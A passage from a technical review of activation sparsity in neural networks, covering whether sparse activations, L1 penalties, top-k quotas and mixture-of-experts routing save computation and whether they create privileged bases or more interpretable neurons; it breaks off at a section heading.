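The sparse programs saved time only when sparsity was high enough. They slowed down the model trained without a penalty, which already had 84% zeros. Training gained more on the RTX PRO 6000 than on the H100. Dense multiplications took about twice as long on the RTX PRO 6000, while some of the sparse operations ran faster.

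Most developers would compare the sparse model with one that uses SiLU. At 1.5 billion parameters, the SiLU model scored 47.1%, about a point higher than the sparse one, and had a lower prediction loss (2.240 compared with 2.297). The models are small and were trained on at most 40 billion tokens, so it is uncertain whether the savings and the small loss in quality would hold at the size of current commercial models.

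Over 30% of the neurons in the sparse model never fired during a training step of about a million tokens. Permanently removing them, as in ordinary pruning, would probably not give the same speedup. When Cetin and colleagues kept resetting the gate weights of dead neurons, nearly all of them recovered, but the average number of active neurons stayed at 29 and the model was still 19.1% faster than the dense one.

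### Does the cost follow the activation?

In these sparse models, a neuron takes almost no work beyond computing its gate unless it fires. Across the layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Cetin and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.996 between a layer's average number of active neurons and its contribution to the speedup. Layers with fewer active neurons saved more time, and the relationship was almost linear.

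The first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked around the sixth. A single token sometimes activated over ten times as many neurons as the layer's average, but this rarely slowed the layer, since the GPU could process other tokens in the meantime. Under the strongest penalty, the skipped matrices took almost no time in any layer, so turning off a few more neurons saved almost no time.

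The amount of computation also varies between tokens, whereas standard top-k routing runs the same number of experts for each. Among common tokens, those that activated the fewest neurons were pieces of web addresses, such as "doi", "nlm" and "gov", and beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". The next token is easy to predict in these cases. Those that activated the most included "loud", "enduring", "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". Tokens at the start of a text also activated many more neurons than later ones. Cetin and colleagues interpret this as more computation for tokens that carry more information or have less context. The examples fit that interpretation, although they come from the two extremes of a ranking.

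### Power use in dense multiplication

Even without skipping, the values in a matrix can affect how much electricity a GPU uses. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that the power draw of an Nvidia A100 differed by up to 67% between dense matrix multiplications of the same size but with different values. Multiplying random numbers used more power. The proposed explanation is that circuits use energy when their input bits change between 0 and 1, and random inputs cause more of these changes.

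The running time changed much less. Tao and colleagues, who review this evidence, give a slowdown of about 4% for the case with 67% more power. These figures imply about 74% more energy for the same number of operations. They also cite a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues in which power varied by nearly 40% while the running time stayed the same.

*FinGraV* (2024) shows that large dense multiplications can draw so much power that the GPU's control software lowers its clock frequency, which slows the chip. Data that cause fewer bit changes use less power, so a program might run slightly faster on them even though it still performs every multiplication.

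Processing a zero may therefore take less energy than processing another value, even when the program doesn't skip the zero. These experiments changed the contents of whole matrices, so they don't measure how much energy a single inactive neuron saves. If the bit-change explanation is right, the arrangement of the zeros also matters, because the input bits stay the same during a long run of zeros but switch back and forth when zeros are scattered among other values.

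## Does training ever respond to the cost of activation?

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how the change would affect the loss, the number that training minimises. In ordinary language-model training, the loss measures only prediction error, not running time or electricity use. Two sets of weights that predict equally well therefore get the same loss, even if one activates 30 neurons per token and the other 900. A program that skips inactive neurons runs the first set faster, but only after training has fixed the weights.

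The cost of activation affects the weights only if a designer adds it to the loss or builds a limit into the architecture. Designers can also compare finished models and keep the designs with lower activation costs.

| Case | How cost enters | Does training discourage one more activation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | It doesn't; a program adds skipping after training | Only if the activation makes predictions worse | Deja Vu, CATS, TEAL |
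| Price | The loss includes a charge for activation | Yes, for every active neuron | ProSparse |
| Quota | The architecture runs a fixed number of units | The total can't rise, so another unit has to drop out | Top-k routing |
| Selection by designers | People choose between architectures | Not within a training run | The choice of $k$ or of the activation function |

### Sparsity without a cost term

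A network can become very sparse even when training doesn't penalize activation. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, trained T5 language models and vision transformers with ReLU and no such penalty. In T5-Base, about half the neurons were active at the start, because random weights make positive and negative inputs equally likely. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% were active, with a range of 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

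Different tokens activated different neurons. In the first layer of a trained T5, 93.5% of neurons were active for less than 10% of about 410,000 tokens, but every neuron was active for at least one. Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. However, when Li and colleagues widened the layers, the number of active neurons rose even as their share fell, so the models were not tending to use as few neurons as possible.

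They used a vision transformer to test three explanations:

- **Meaningful labels.** They replaced every label with a random one. Fewer than 10% of neurons were still active in every layer.
- **The structure of natural images.** They replaced the images with random pixels, and again fewer than 10% were active in every layer.
- **Spare capacity to memorise the training data.** They supplied new random images with random labels throughout training, so the model never saw the same pair twice. The middle layers now had roughly 10% to 20% active neurons, still far below the initial 50%.

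Each change affected the level of sparsity, but none removed it. Li and colleagues tentatively attributed it to the training process itself, and gave a mathematical argument for the start of training. Suppose a network ends with $f(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$, where $p$ is the list of pre-activations and column $v_i$ of $V$ contains neuron $i$'s output weights. With the squared error $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x) - y\rVert^2$, the gradient for an active neuron is

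$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(p_j)\,\langle v_j, v_i\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle$$

At the start, the output weights are random, average zero and have no relation to the target $y$. On average, every term vanishes except the one where $j = i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}\right] = p_i\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_i\rVert^2 > 0$$

A positive gradient means gradient descent lowers $p_i$. Take a neuron whose output weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a target of 1. If the neuron's value is 2, the output is 2 or −2 and the error is 0.5 or 4.5, which averages 2.5. The average error falls to 1 if the value is 1, and to 0.5 if it is 0. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, so turning it down improves the prediction. This would be true even if a zero took more work to process than any other number.

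The argument stops applying once training has adjusted $V$ to the targets. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, add that it covers only the last layer, and that other explanations assume shallow networks or special training techniques. Their own account covers deep networks throughout training. It relies on flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes barely increase the loss. Noise in gradient descent tends to push a network out of sharper minima. For ReLU layers, they derive an equality of the form

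$$\text{share of active neurons} = \frac{\text{augmented flatness}}{\lVert\text{layer inputs}\rVert^2 \times |\text{gradients}|^2}$$

The numerator is a weighted sum of several flatness measures, and lower values mean a flatter minimum. The link between flatness and sparse activation is intuitive because slight changes to an inactive neuron's input weights usually leave it inactive and the output unchanged. In the experiments, the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so the share of active neurons fell. An equality can't establish which quantity causes the others to change, but if Peng and colleagues are right, the explanation again involves no cost for activation.

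Not every network becomes sparse by itself. Li and colleagues found no sparsity in a BERT language model with the tanh activation function, which has no flat region at zero.

Models with SiLU or GELU have no exact zeros, but many of their activations can be removed with little loss in performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept only as many of the largest values in a vector as were needed to reach a chosen share of its total absolute size. For values of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a share of 80%, this keeps the 5 and the 3. They measured how many values they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its original performance. Across Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, larger models generally tolerated more removal. Nothing in the training of these models rewarded limiting activations, so the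 tolerance is a by-product.

Early exits are another way to save computation after training. Designers add small classifiers at intermediate layers, and the model stops as soon as one of them is confident enough. Training improves the classifiers, but in the usual version the loss doesn't reward an earlier exit. Scardapane and colleagues point out that in this version the full network still runs during training and a rule outside the network determines when to stop.

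### A price in the loss

The simplest way to penalize activation is an L1 penalty like that of Cetin and colleagues. If it adds $\lambda|h_i|$ to the loss for each neuron $i$, it contributes $\lambda$ to the gradient for every active ReLU neuron, whatever the neuron's value. If increasing $h_i$ would lower the prediction error at a rate of 0.03 per unit, training still increases $h_i$ when $\lambda = 0.01$, but decreases it when $\lambda = 0.05$ and may eventually turn the neuron off. *Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks* (Davis and Arel, 2013) added this penalty because a network without one may not become sparse enough for skipping to be worthwhile.

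Li and colleagues measured how much penalizing activation increases sparsity beyond the level that appears without a penalty. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-1k, a standard image classification dataset, with penalties of different strengths.

| Penalty strength | Active neurons | Accuracy | Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 74.85% | 39.54% |
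| 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% | 42.42% |
| 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% | 42.78% |
| 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% | 41.90% |
| 1.0 | 1.60% | 73.21% | 40.26% |

Training without a penalty had already removed most of the activity, but the strongest penalty cut the remainder by more than two thirds and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. In the language models of Cetin and colleagues, a similar penalty turned off nearly all the neurons that were still active without it, and accounted for much more of the reduction in activity.

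An L1 penalty depends on the size of each activation, while the amount of computation depends on how many neurons are active. A neuron with a value of 0.01 takes as much work to process as one with a value of 10. Training could therefore halve the penalty without reducing computation, by halving all the neurons' values and doubling their output weights. The layer's output and the number of active neurons would stay the same. The measured drops in activity show that the penalty does turn neurons off in practice, but it penalizes computation only indirectly.

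### A policy that learns which blocks to run

A more direct approach is to penalize the decision to run a unit, as Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues did in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*. They divided each hidden layer into blocks of neurons and trained a small policy that gives each block a probability of running, based on the output of the layer below. For each input, the program randomly selects blocks according to these probabilities and computes only those.

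Since a random on/off choice has no useful gradient, they trained the policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely when a low prediction error follows them. They also added two penalties for missing a target rate $\tau$. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the probability that block $j$ runs for example $i$, these are

$$L_b = \sum_j \Big|\operatorname*{mean}_i \sigma_{ij} - \tau\Big|, \qquad L_e = \operatorname*{mean}_i \Big|\operatorname*{mean}_j \sigma_{ij} - \tau\Big|$$

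The penalty $L_b$ pushes each block to run for a share $\tau$ of the examples, and $L_e$ pushes each example to use a share $\tau$ of the blocks. Because the probabilities vary smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can reduce both penalties. A third term rewards the policy for varying each block's probability between examples.

These penalties discourage using an additional block when the average is above $\tau$ and encourage it when the average is below, which pushes the average toward $\tau$.

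The researchers also tried training on prediction error alone. The policy then ran more units, with probabilities close to one, or shut some units off very early. Even with the penalties, REINFORCE pushed the probabilities up. One of the best models for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, had a target of running 1/16 of its blocks (about 6%) but ran about 18%. So in this design, the penalty created the pressure for sparsity, and the prediction error worked against it.

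That model had an error rate of 49.7%, the same as an ordinary network that took about four times as long on one processor core. Networks that chose their blocks at random had error rates of 59% or more, so the learned choice mattered. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the conditional network had an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 1.9% for an ordinary network of the same size and 2.8% for one that did a similar amount of computation. Training took 1.5 to 3 times as long. These networks were small and had high error rates on CIFAR-10, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would be useful in a large model.

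### A quota in the architecture

Top-k routing fixes the number of experts in advance. If a token needs only one expert and $k$ is eight, the other seven run anyway. If a ninth expert would help, it can run only by displacing one of the eight. Experts therefore compete with one another, but training does not push the total down. Routers that let the number vary need a penalty or some other limit to keep it low.

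A designer can impose the same kind of quota on neurons. Li and colleagues kept only the $k$ largest neuron values in each layer of T5 throughout training. With $k = 128$, the 3-billion-parameter model used fewer than 1% of its 16,384 neurons per layer and lost about 0.3 points of accuracy.

*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a quota to a newer design that doesn't use ReLU. The model is a modified version of Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, trained from scratch with the same data and procedure as the original. Each feed-forward layer has 13,824 neurons, of which about 8% may be active. The layer uses 1,024 of the token vector's 2,304 coordinates to score every neuron, and the remaining coordinates only for the neurons it selects. The predictor is therefore part of the layer and is trained with it.

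Sorting thousands of scores for every token would make training very slow. You and colleagues instead estimate the cutoff from the mean and standard deviation of the scores $x$:

$$\theta = \mathrm{mean}(x) + \mathrm{std}(x)\,Q\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons and $Q$ gives the cutoff for a standard normal distribution. Keeping 8% of the scores requires a cutoff about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The layer subtracts $\theta$ from every score and sets negative results to zero. With $\theta = 1$, scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1 become 2, 0.5, 0 and 0.

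This operation connects the quota to a price, because its result is also the solution to a small optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \theta\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - z\rVert_2^2$$

The solution balances closeness to the original scores against a penalty of $\theta$ per unit of activation. The threshold acts as an L1 penalty coefficient that the layer resets for each token, so that about $k$ neurons remain active. But this penalty isn't in the training loss. If training halved all the scores, the mean, standard deviation and threshold would halve too, and about 8% of the neurons would still be active. With a fixed L1 coefficient, by contrast, training can lower the penalty by reducing activity.

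The share of active neurons stayed close to 8% throughout training. The finished model roughly matched Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks, although its training loss was slightly higher. When the number of earlier tokens each token could attend to was also limited, the model needed 2.5 times fewer operations. For a single user, it generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and up to 1.40 times as fast on a low-end GPU.

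### Selection by designers

The quota still has to be chosen by hand. In short training runs, You et al. found that quality hardly changed when 5% to 10% of neurons were active but fell at 3%, and they chose 8%. The number of coordinates used for scoring also had to be a multiple of 256 because of how the model was divided across chips. Cost and hardware therefore shaped the architecture before the main training run began, but neither affected the weights through the gradients.

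Selection can also work against sparsity. When developers replaced ReLU with smoother functions, they gave up ReLU's zeros. Those zeros had not made models faster on standard software, so developers comparing quality and speed had no reason to keep them.

### The energy cost of a spike

The brain resembles a sparse network in that only a small share of its neurons fire at any one time. *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001), which You and colleagues cite, estimates that spikes account for about 47% of the energy that rodent grey matter uses for signalling, and the upkeep of resting neurons for about 13%. Each additional spike therefore uses more energy, but a silent neuron still uses a little. Similarly, a sparse model running on software that skips inactive neurons has to compute a neuron's gate even when it can skip the rest of that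 neuron's computation. The comparison fails for an ordinary dense network, where a zero takes as much arithmetic as any other value, and it doesn't explain the sparsity that Li and colleagues observed, which arose without any such saving. An L1 penalty does discourage activation during training, but in proportion to its size, whereas a spike is all or nothing. Evolution may have favoured brains that need less food, but that pressure acts between generations, so it is more like designers choosing an architecture than gradient descent adjusting weights.

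## Does skipping computation create a privileged basis?

One can test whether a basis is privileged by rotating a layer's coordinates and checking whether a matching change to the neighbouring weights restores the original function. If it does for every rotation, the architecture does not favour any particular set of axes.

### The symmetry test

Take a hidden layer with no activation function, which computes $xW_1W_2$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

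$$(xW_1A)(A^{-1}W_2) = xW_1W_2$$

The hidden vector changes from $xW_1$ to $xW_1A$, but the output stays the same for every input. One can therefore rotate, stretch or mix the hidden coordinates freely.

An activation function $f$ restricts this freedom. The change $A$ now happens before $f$, and the next matrix has to undo its effect after $f$. This is possible only if there is a matrix $B$ such that

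$$f(hA) = f(h)\,B \quad \text{for every } h$$

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes pass this test for several activation functions in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. With ReLU, the only changes that pass are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. Suppose the values entering ReLU are (3, −1), so the output is (3, 0). Doubling the input gives (6, −2), ReLU turns this into (6, 0), and halving the result gives (3, 0) again. Rotating the input by 45 degrees instead gives (2.83, 1.41). ReLU leaves both values unchanged because they are positive, so rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

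Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse, that one can recover the neuron axes from the set of permitted changes alone. This does not require exact zeros. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that GELU also permits only reordering combined with rescaling. In a gated layer, the coordinate-by-coordinate product also rules out rotation.

So the neuron axes are privileged even without skipping. Skipping exact zeros doesn't change the network's function, so it can't change the result of the test.

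### Does the symmetry matter in trained networks?

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They transformed the values entering one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

They also tested whether removing the activation function makes the axes less meaningful. Network dissection counts the units that respond to one of a set of predefined visual concepts. In a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier with a ReLU on the output of each residual block, the count fell as they rotated the coordinates away from the neuron axes. When they trained a version without those ReLUs, rotation no longer lowered the count, but the count was much lower to begin with. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation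 function at that point, rotation raised the count.

This is good evidence that activation functions encourage features to align with axes, at least in vision models, but the alignment is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. A general linear map between them preserved nearly all the accuracy, while a map that could only reorder and rescale neurons reduced accuracy by up to about 10% at most of the layers. If separately trained networks learned the same neurons in a different order, the restricted map would have worked as well as the general one.

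Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that uses SiLU, gives related evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched it for circuits, which are small sets of units that largely account for a model's behaviour on a task. When the task was to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, to which no activation function applies. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons' privileged axes explain this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privilege, because the layer also has several times as many neurons as output coordinates. But skipping cannot be the cause, because the model uses every neuron for every token.

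### Cost depends on the axes

When a program skips zeros, rotating the hidden vector can change how much computation the program does, which the symmetry test misses. In the hidden layer without an activation function, the hidden vector for some token might be (3, 0). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12). The network's output is the same, but the program has to process two units instead of one.

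An L1 penalty also differs between the two vectors, rising from 3 to 4.24. The sum of squares is 9 for both, so a penalty on that sum doesn't distinguish them. Among all vectors of a given length, those that lie along an axis have the fewest active units and the smallest L1 penalty.

As with any activation penalty, this difference can influence the weights only through training or selection. An L1 penalty during training favours axes, and a designer who compares finished models by speed may favour them too. If skipping starts after training, it is too late to favour either version of the layer.

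In a ReLU layer, a penalty would strengthen a preference that the activation function already creates. Even then, a neuron that takes little computation need not have a single meaning. Suppose two features never occur on the same token. A token with either feature activates one neuron, whether the features have separate neurons or share one, so the amount of computation is the same. Prediction error may still favour separate neurons, because later layers can't distinguish the features using a shared neuron alone.

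### An expert is a privileged group

In a mixture-of-experts layer, neuron $j$ of expert $i$ has a value $h_{ij}$ and a row of output weights $w_{ij}$. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \sum_j h_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

All the neurons in an expert share the same multiplier $g_i$. In the earlier example with four experts, the multipliers were 0.731, 0.269, 0 and 0. Moving a neuron from expert 1 to expert 3 would reduce its multiplier for that token from 0.731 to zero and change the output. Adjusting the neuron's own weights could not fix this for every token, because the two experts run on different tokens.

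You can still reorder the neurons within an expert without changing the function, and you can reorder whole experts if each keeps its router vector. An ordinary layer with four neurons allows 24 orders. If the same four neurons form two experts of two neurons each, only eight orders preserve the function, because you can only swap the two experts and swap the neurons within each.

Routing by itself doesn't privilege the axes inside an expert. If the experts had no activation function, one could rotate each expert's hidden coordinates freely but not mix them with another expert's. Routing therefore privileges each expert's coordinates as a group, and the activation function privileges the individual axes within that group.

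The boundary between experts exists because they run on different tokens. DeepSeekMoE's shared experts run on every token with no multiplier, so they aren't privileged units, even though they are called experts. One could swap neurons between two of them, or merge them into one wider network, without changing the output.

In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result for softmax routers that select more than one expert. They treated each expert as a black box and excluded special cases, such as two identical experts. Under these assumptions, the only changes that preserve the function are relabelling the experts and adding the same constant vector to every router vector (and, if the router has bias terms, the same constant to every score). In the example, adding (1, 1) to every router vector raises all four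 scores by 3, from 2, 1, 0 and −1 to 5, 4, 3 and 2. The weights stay the same because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

The proof matters for anyone who studies an expert in isolation. An expert's outputs on inputs the router never sends it have no effect on the model, so training doesn't constrain them. Two models can compute the same function even if their corresponding experts differ on those inputs. The network's structure therefore singles out an expert only together with the tokens it receives.

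Tran and colleagues matched up the experts of independently trained models by relabelling them, then averaged the models' weights in varying proportions. The loss stayed low at every proportion. This suggests that separate training runs can find similar solutions with the experts in a different order, although it doesn't show that any expert has a meaning a person could state.

### Does routing privilege axes in the residual stream?

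The router scores a token by the dot product $x \cdot e_i$, which doesn't change if both vectors rotate together. In the example, $x = (1, 2)$ and $e_1 = (2, 0)$ give a score of 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 2.12) and (1.41, 1.41), and the score is still 2.

Routing doesn't privilege any axis of the residual stream. If you rotate the stream together with the router and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, each token still goes to the same experts with the same routing weights.

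The router responds to particular directions, its own vectors $e_i$, but so does any matrix that reads from the residual stream. We can find these directions only by looking at the trained weights, so they don't meet Nanda's criterion that a privileged basis should be predictable from the architecture. With a softmax router, even the individual vectors are partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves the router's output unchanged.

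### When a method skips residual-stream coordinates

Some methods set coordinates of the residual stream to zero. In the second stage of ReLU conversion, Mirzadeh and colleagues placed a ReLU after each normalisation layer. Each ReLU acts on the stream's coordinates separately, so rotating the stream would change the function the network computes. The ReLUs therefore privilege axes that the architecture previously treated like any others, and they would do so even if no program skipped the zeros.

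TEAL's thresholds have a similar effect without any training. They change the model's function slightly, in a way that depends on the axes. The sparse model therefore has privileged axes in its residual stream, but the original model was trained without the thresholds, so its weights could not adapt to them.

This leaves the designer free to choose other axes. Suppose a layer's inputs mostly lie close to a diagonal, as (2.12, 2.12) does. Both coordinates are large, so neither is safe to drop. Rotating that input by −45 degrees gives about (3, 0), and the second coordinate is now safe to drop.

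Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *La RoSA*, use this freedom to make existing models sparser without further training. They run 16 text samples through a model and apply principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. These directions become the new axes for each layer's input. For every token, the program keeps a fixed number of the largest rotated coordinates and skips the weights for the others.

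If $Q$ is the rotation and $S$ the operation that keeps the largest values, a matrix multiplication $xW$ becomes

$$S(xQ)\,(Q^{T}W)$$

The program computes $Q^{T}W$ once, in advance. It also builds the rotation of $x$ into the weights that write to the residual stream, so most of the rotation adds no computation at run time. Root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its length, still works because rotation preserves length. But if each layer has its own rotation, converting the stream from one set of axes to the next takes some extra computation between layers.

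The table shows perplexity when the model skips half its weights for each token. All the sparse versions use the same rule for keeping the largest values.

| Axes | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Extra computation before skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model, nothing skipped | 6.13 | 5.47 | none |
| Original axes | 7.71 | 6.02 | none |
| One rotation for the whole model | 7.76 | 6.03 | none |
| One rotation per layer | 7.22 | 5.87 | 6–7% |
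| Separate rotations for attention and feed-forward layers | 7.21 | 5.86 | about 13% |

A separate rotation for each layer recovers about a third of the loss in Llama 3 8B and about a quarter in Llama 2 7B. A single rotation for the whole model is slightly worse than none, so no single set of axes in the residual stream seems to suit every layer. With a rotation per layer, Llama 2 7B generated text on an A100 GPU 1.38 times as fast as the complete model.

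Rotation accounts for only part of La RoSA's advantage over TEAL. For Llama 2 7B at the same sparsity, perplexity was 6.80 with TEAL and 5.87 with La RoSA. Most of that improvement came from keeping a fixed number of values instead of using thresholds, and from tuning the sparsity for each matrix. For Llama 3 8B, TEAL's perplexity was 7.56, so La RoSA was better only with the rotation.

QuaRot, a method for storing models at lower numerical precision, rotates the same coordinates for the opposite purpose. It spreads unusually large values across all coordinates, because a few extreme values make rounding less accurate. The complete model computes the same function in either basis. So where the architecture permits rotation, engineers choose the basis in which skipping saves computation, and their choice is little evidence of which units are privileged in the network itself.

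In La RoSA, Liu, Xu and colleagues leave the neuron activations entering the down projection in their original axes. The gated layer multiplies the outputs of the gate and up projections coordinate by coordinate, so a rotation can't be built into those projections.

### Residual-stream axes are privileged anyway

Trained models have special axes in their residual streams, even though the symmetry test implies that an ordinary residual stream should have none. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would instead contribute a little to every coordinate.

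In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a cutoff, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(x_i - \bar{x})^4\big]}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\big[(x_i - \bar{x})^2\big]\big)^2}$$

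Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the coordinates. A vector made of features in random directions should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one more is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The researchers then ruled out possible causes. Standard layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, but replacing it with a version that doesn't did not remove the extreme values. Limited numerical precision could also have been the cause, since adding large and small numbers in the same coordinate loses accuracy, but rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

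Finally, they trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every connection had a different rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared there too. The layers seem to produce these values together, and only when they share a set of coordinates.

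The main remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam. Elhage and colleagues considered it the likely cause but did not claim to have proved it. Ordinary gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates rotates the step. Adam divides each coordinate of the step by a running measure of the size of that coordinate's recent gradients. For a gradient of (3, 1), its first step has the direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is still (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) when rotated back. Adam therefore moves the weights differently depending on the axes in which the program stores them.

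Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent. Kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value with Adam and stayed close to normal with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, but they trained both models to the same loss, so poorer training can't explain the difference.

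Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in a larger model, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. In this model, gradient descent also led to worse predictions, so they built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's rescaling and rotates the resulting step back. It removed the extreme values without making the model worse. This strongly supports the explanation, because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's rescaling and changes only the axes it acts along.

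It is less clear whether these axes mean anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they don't, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features do align with them. *S2D* (2026) treats the extreme sizes as a preventable by-product of the optimiser, but holds that the dominant directions carry meaningful information. Skipping computation does not explain these axes, because these models processed every coordinate for every token.

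The effect may also differ in newer models trained with the Muon optimiser instead of Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling the update to each entry separately. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Muon removes privileged bases from the weight matrices but doesn't reduce extreme activations enough on its own, which suggests that Adam isn't the only source of those activations.

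## Does sparse routing make neurons and experts easier to interpret?

An expert and its individual neurons are privileged units, but learned features may not line up with them. Sparse routing might help by reducing the need for superposition, in which several features share neurons. A dense network computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron that served only one rare feature would waste computation on all the tokens where that feature is absent. Sharing neurons among several rare features reduces this waste. In a mixture-of-experts model, an unselected expert takes no computation, so the model can have many more neurons for the same computation per token, and each neuron can serve fewer features.

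Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, develop this argument from a remark in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They add that the router divides features among the experts, so each feature competes for space only with others in the same expert.

Developers already make routing sparser to improve performance, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that this trend could also make the next generation of models transparent by design. If they are right, researchers would rely less on sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

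### A toy mixture of experts

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy network of the 2022 superposition paper. Each expert $e$ is a copy of it, with its own matrix $W^e$ from the features $x$ to a few hidden dimensions:

$$\hat{x}^e = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{T}W^e x + b^e\big)$$

A router selects $k$ experts, and the output is the weighted sum of their reconstructions.

One experiment used 20 features, each present in 10% of inputs and each 30% less important than the one before. A dense network with six hidden dimensions learned ten features. A mixture of three experts with two dimensions each, one of which ran at a time, learned eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but in the mixture only features in the same expert could, and some of those still overlapped. Eight features make 28 pairs, but if the experts hold three, three and two of them, only seven pairs can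 interfere.

In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 equally important features, divided a total of 20 hidden dimensions in different ways, and measured features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a vector of length about 1, so adding up the squared lengths roughly counts the features. A network that stores 40 features in 20 dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 means superposition.

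| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts run per input | Dimensions used per input | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 | highest |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | second |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | third |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | lowest |

The mixtures tended to store about as many features as they had dimensions, while the dense network stored more. However, routing sparsity was 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 in the three mixtures, so this trend follows the number of experts, not routing sparsity. Chaudhari and colleagues did vary routing sparsity in even smaller networks, which had two or three features and up to three experts and ran one expert at a time. More experts again generally meant less superposition, but each added expert also increased the network's total capacity.

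The dense network had a lower reconstruction loss than the mixtures at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this advantage to superposition, which let the dense network store more features. The mixtures' cleaner representations therefore came partly from leaving features out.

There is also a gap between this result and any claim about neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues state that when they call a model "more monosemantic", they mean only that it has less superposition, and that features can be free of interference without lining up with neurons. Their networks couldn't have tested alignment anyway. An expert's hidden layer has no activation function, so by the symmetry test its axes aren't privileged. (With one dimension per expert there is only one axis, so a single stored feature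 lines up with it automatically.)

Less superposition doesn't guarantee more interpretable neurons in real models either. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic units also arise in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions.

### Probing the neurons of language models

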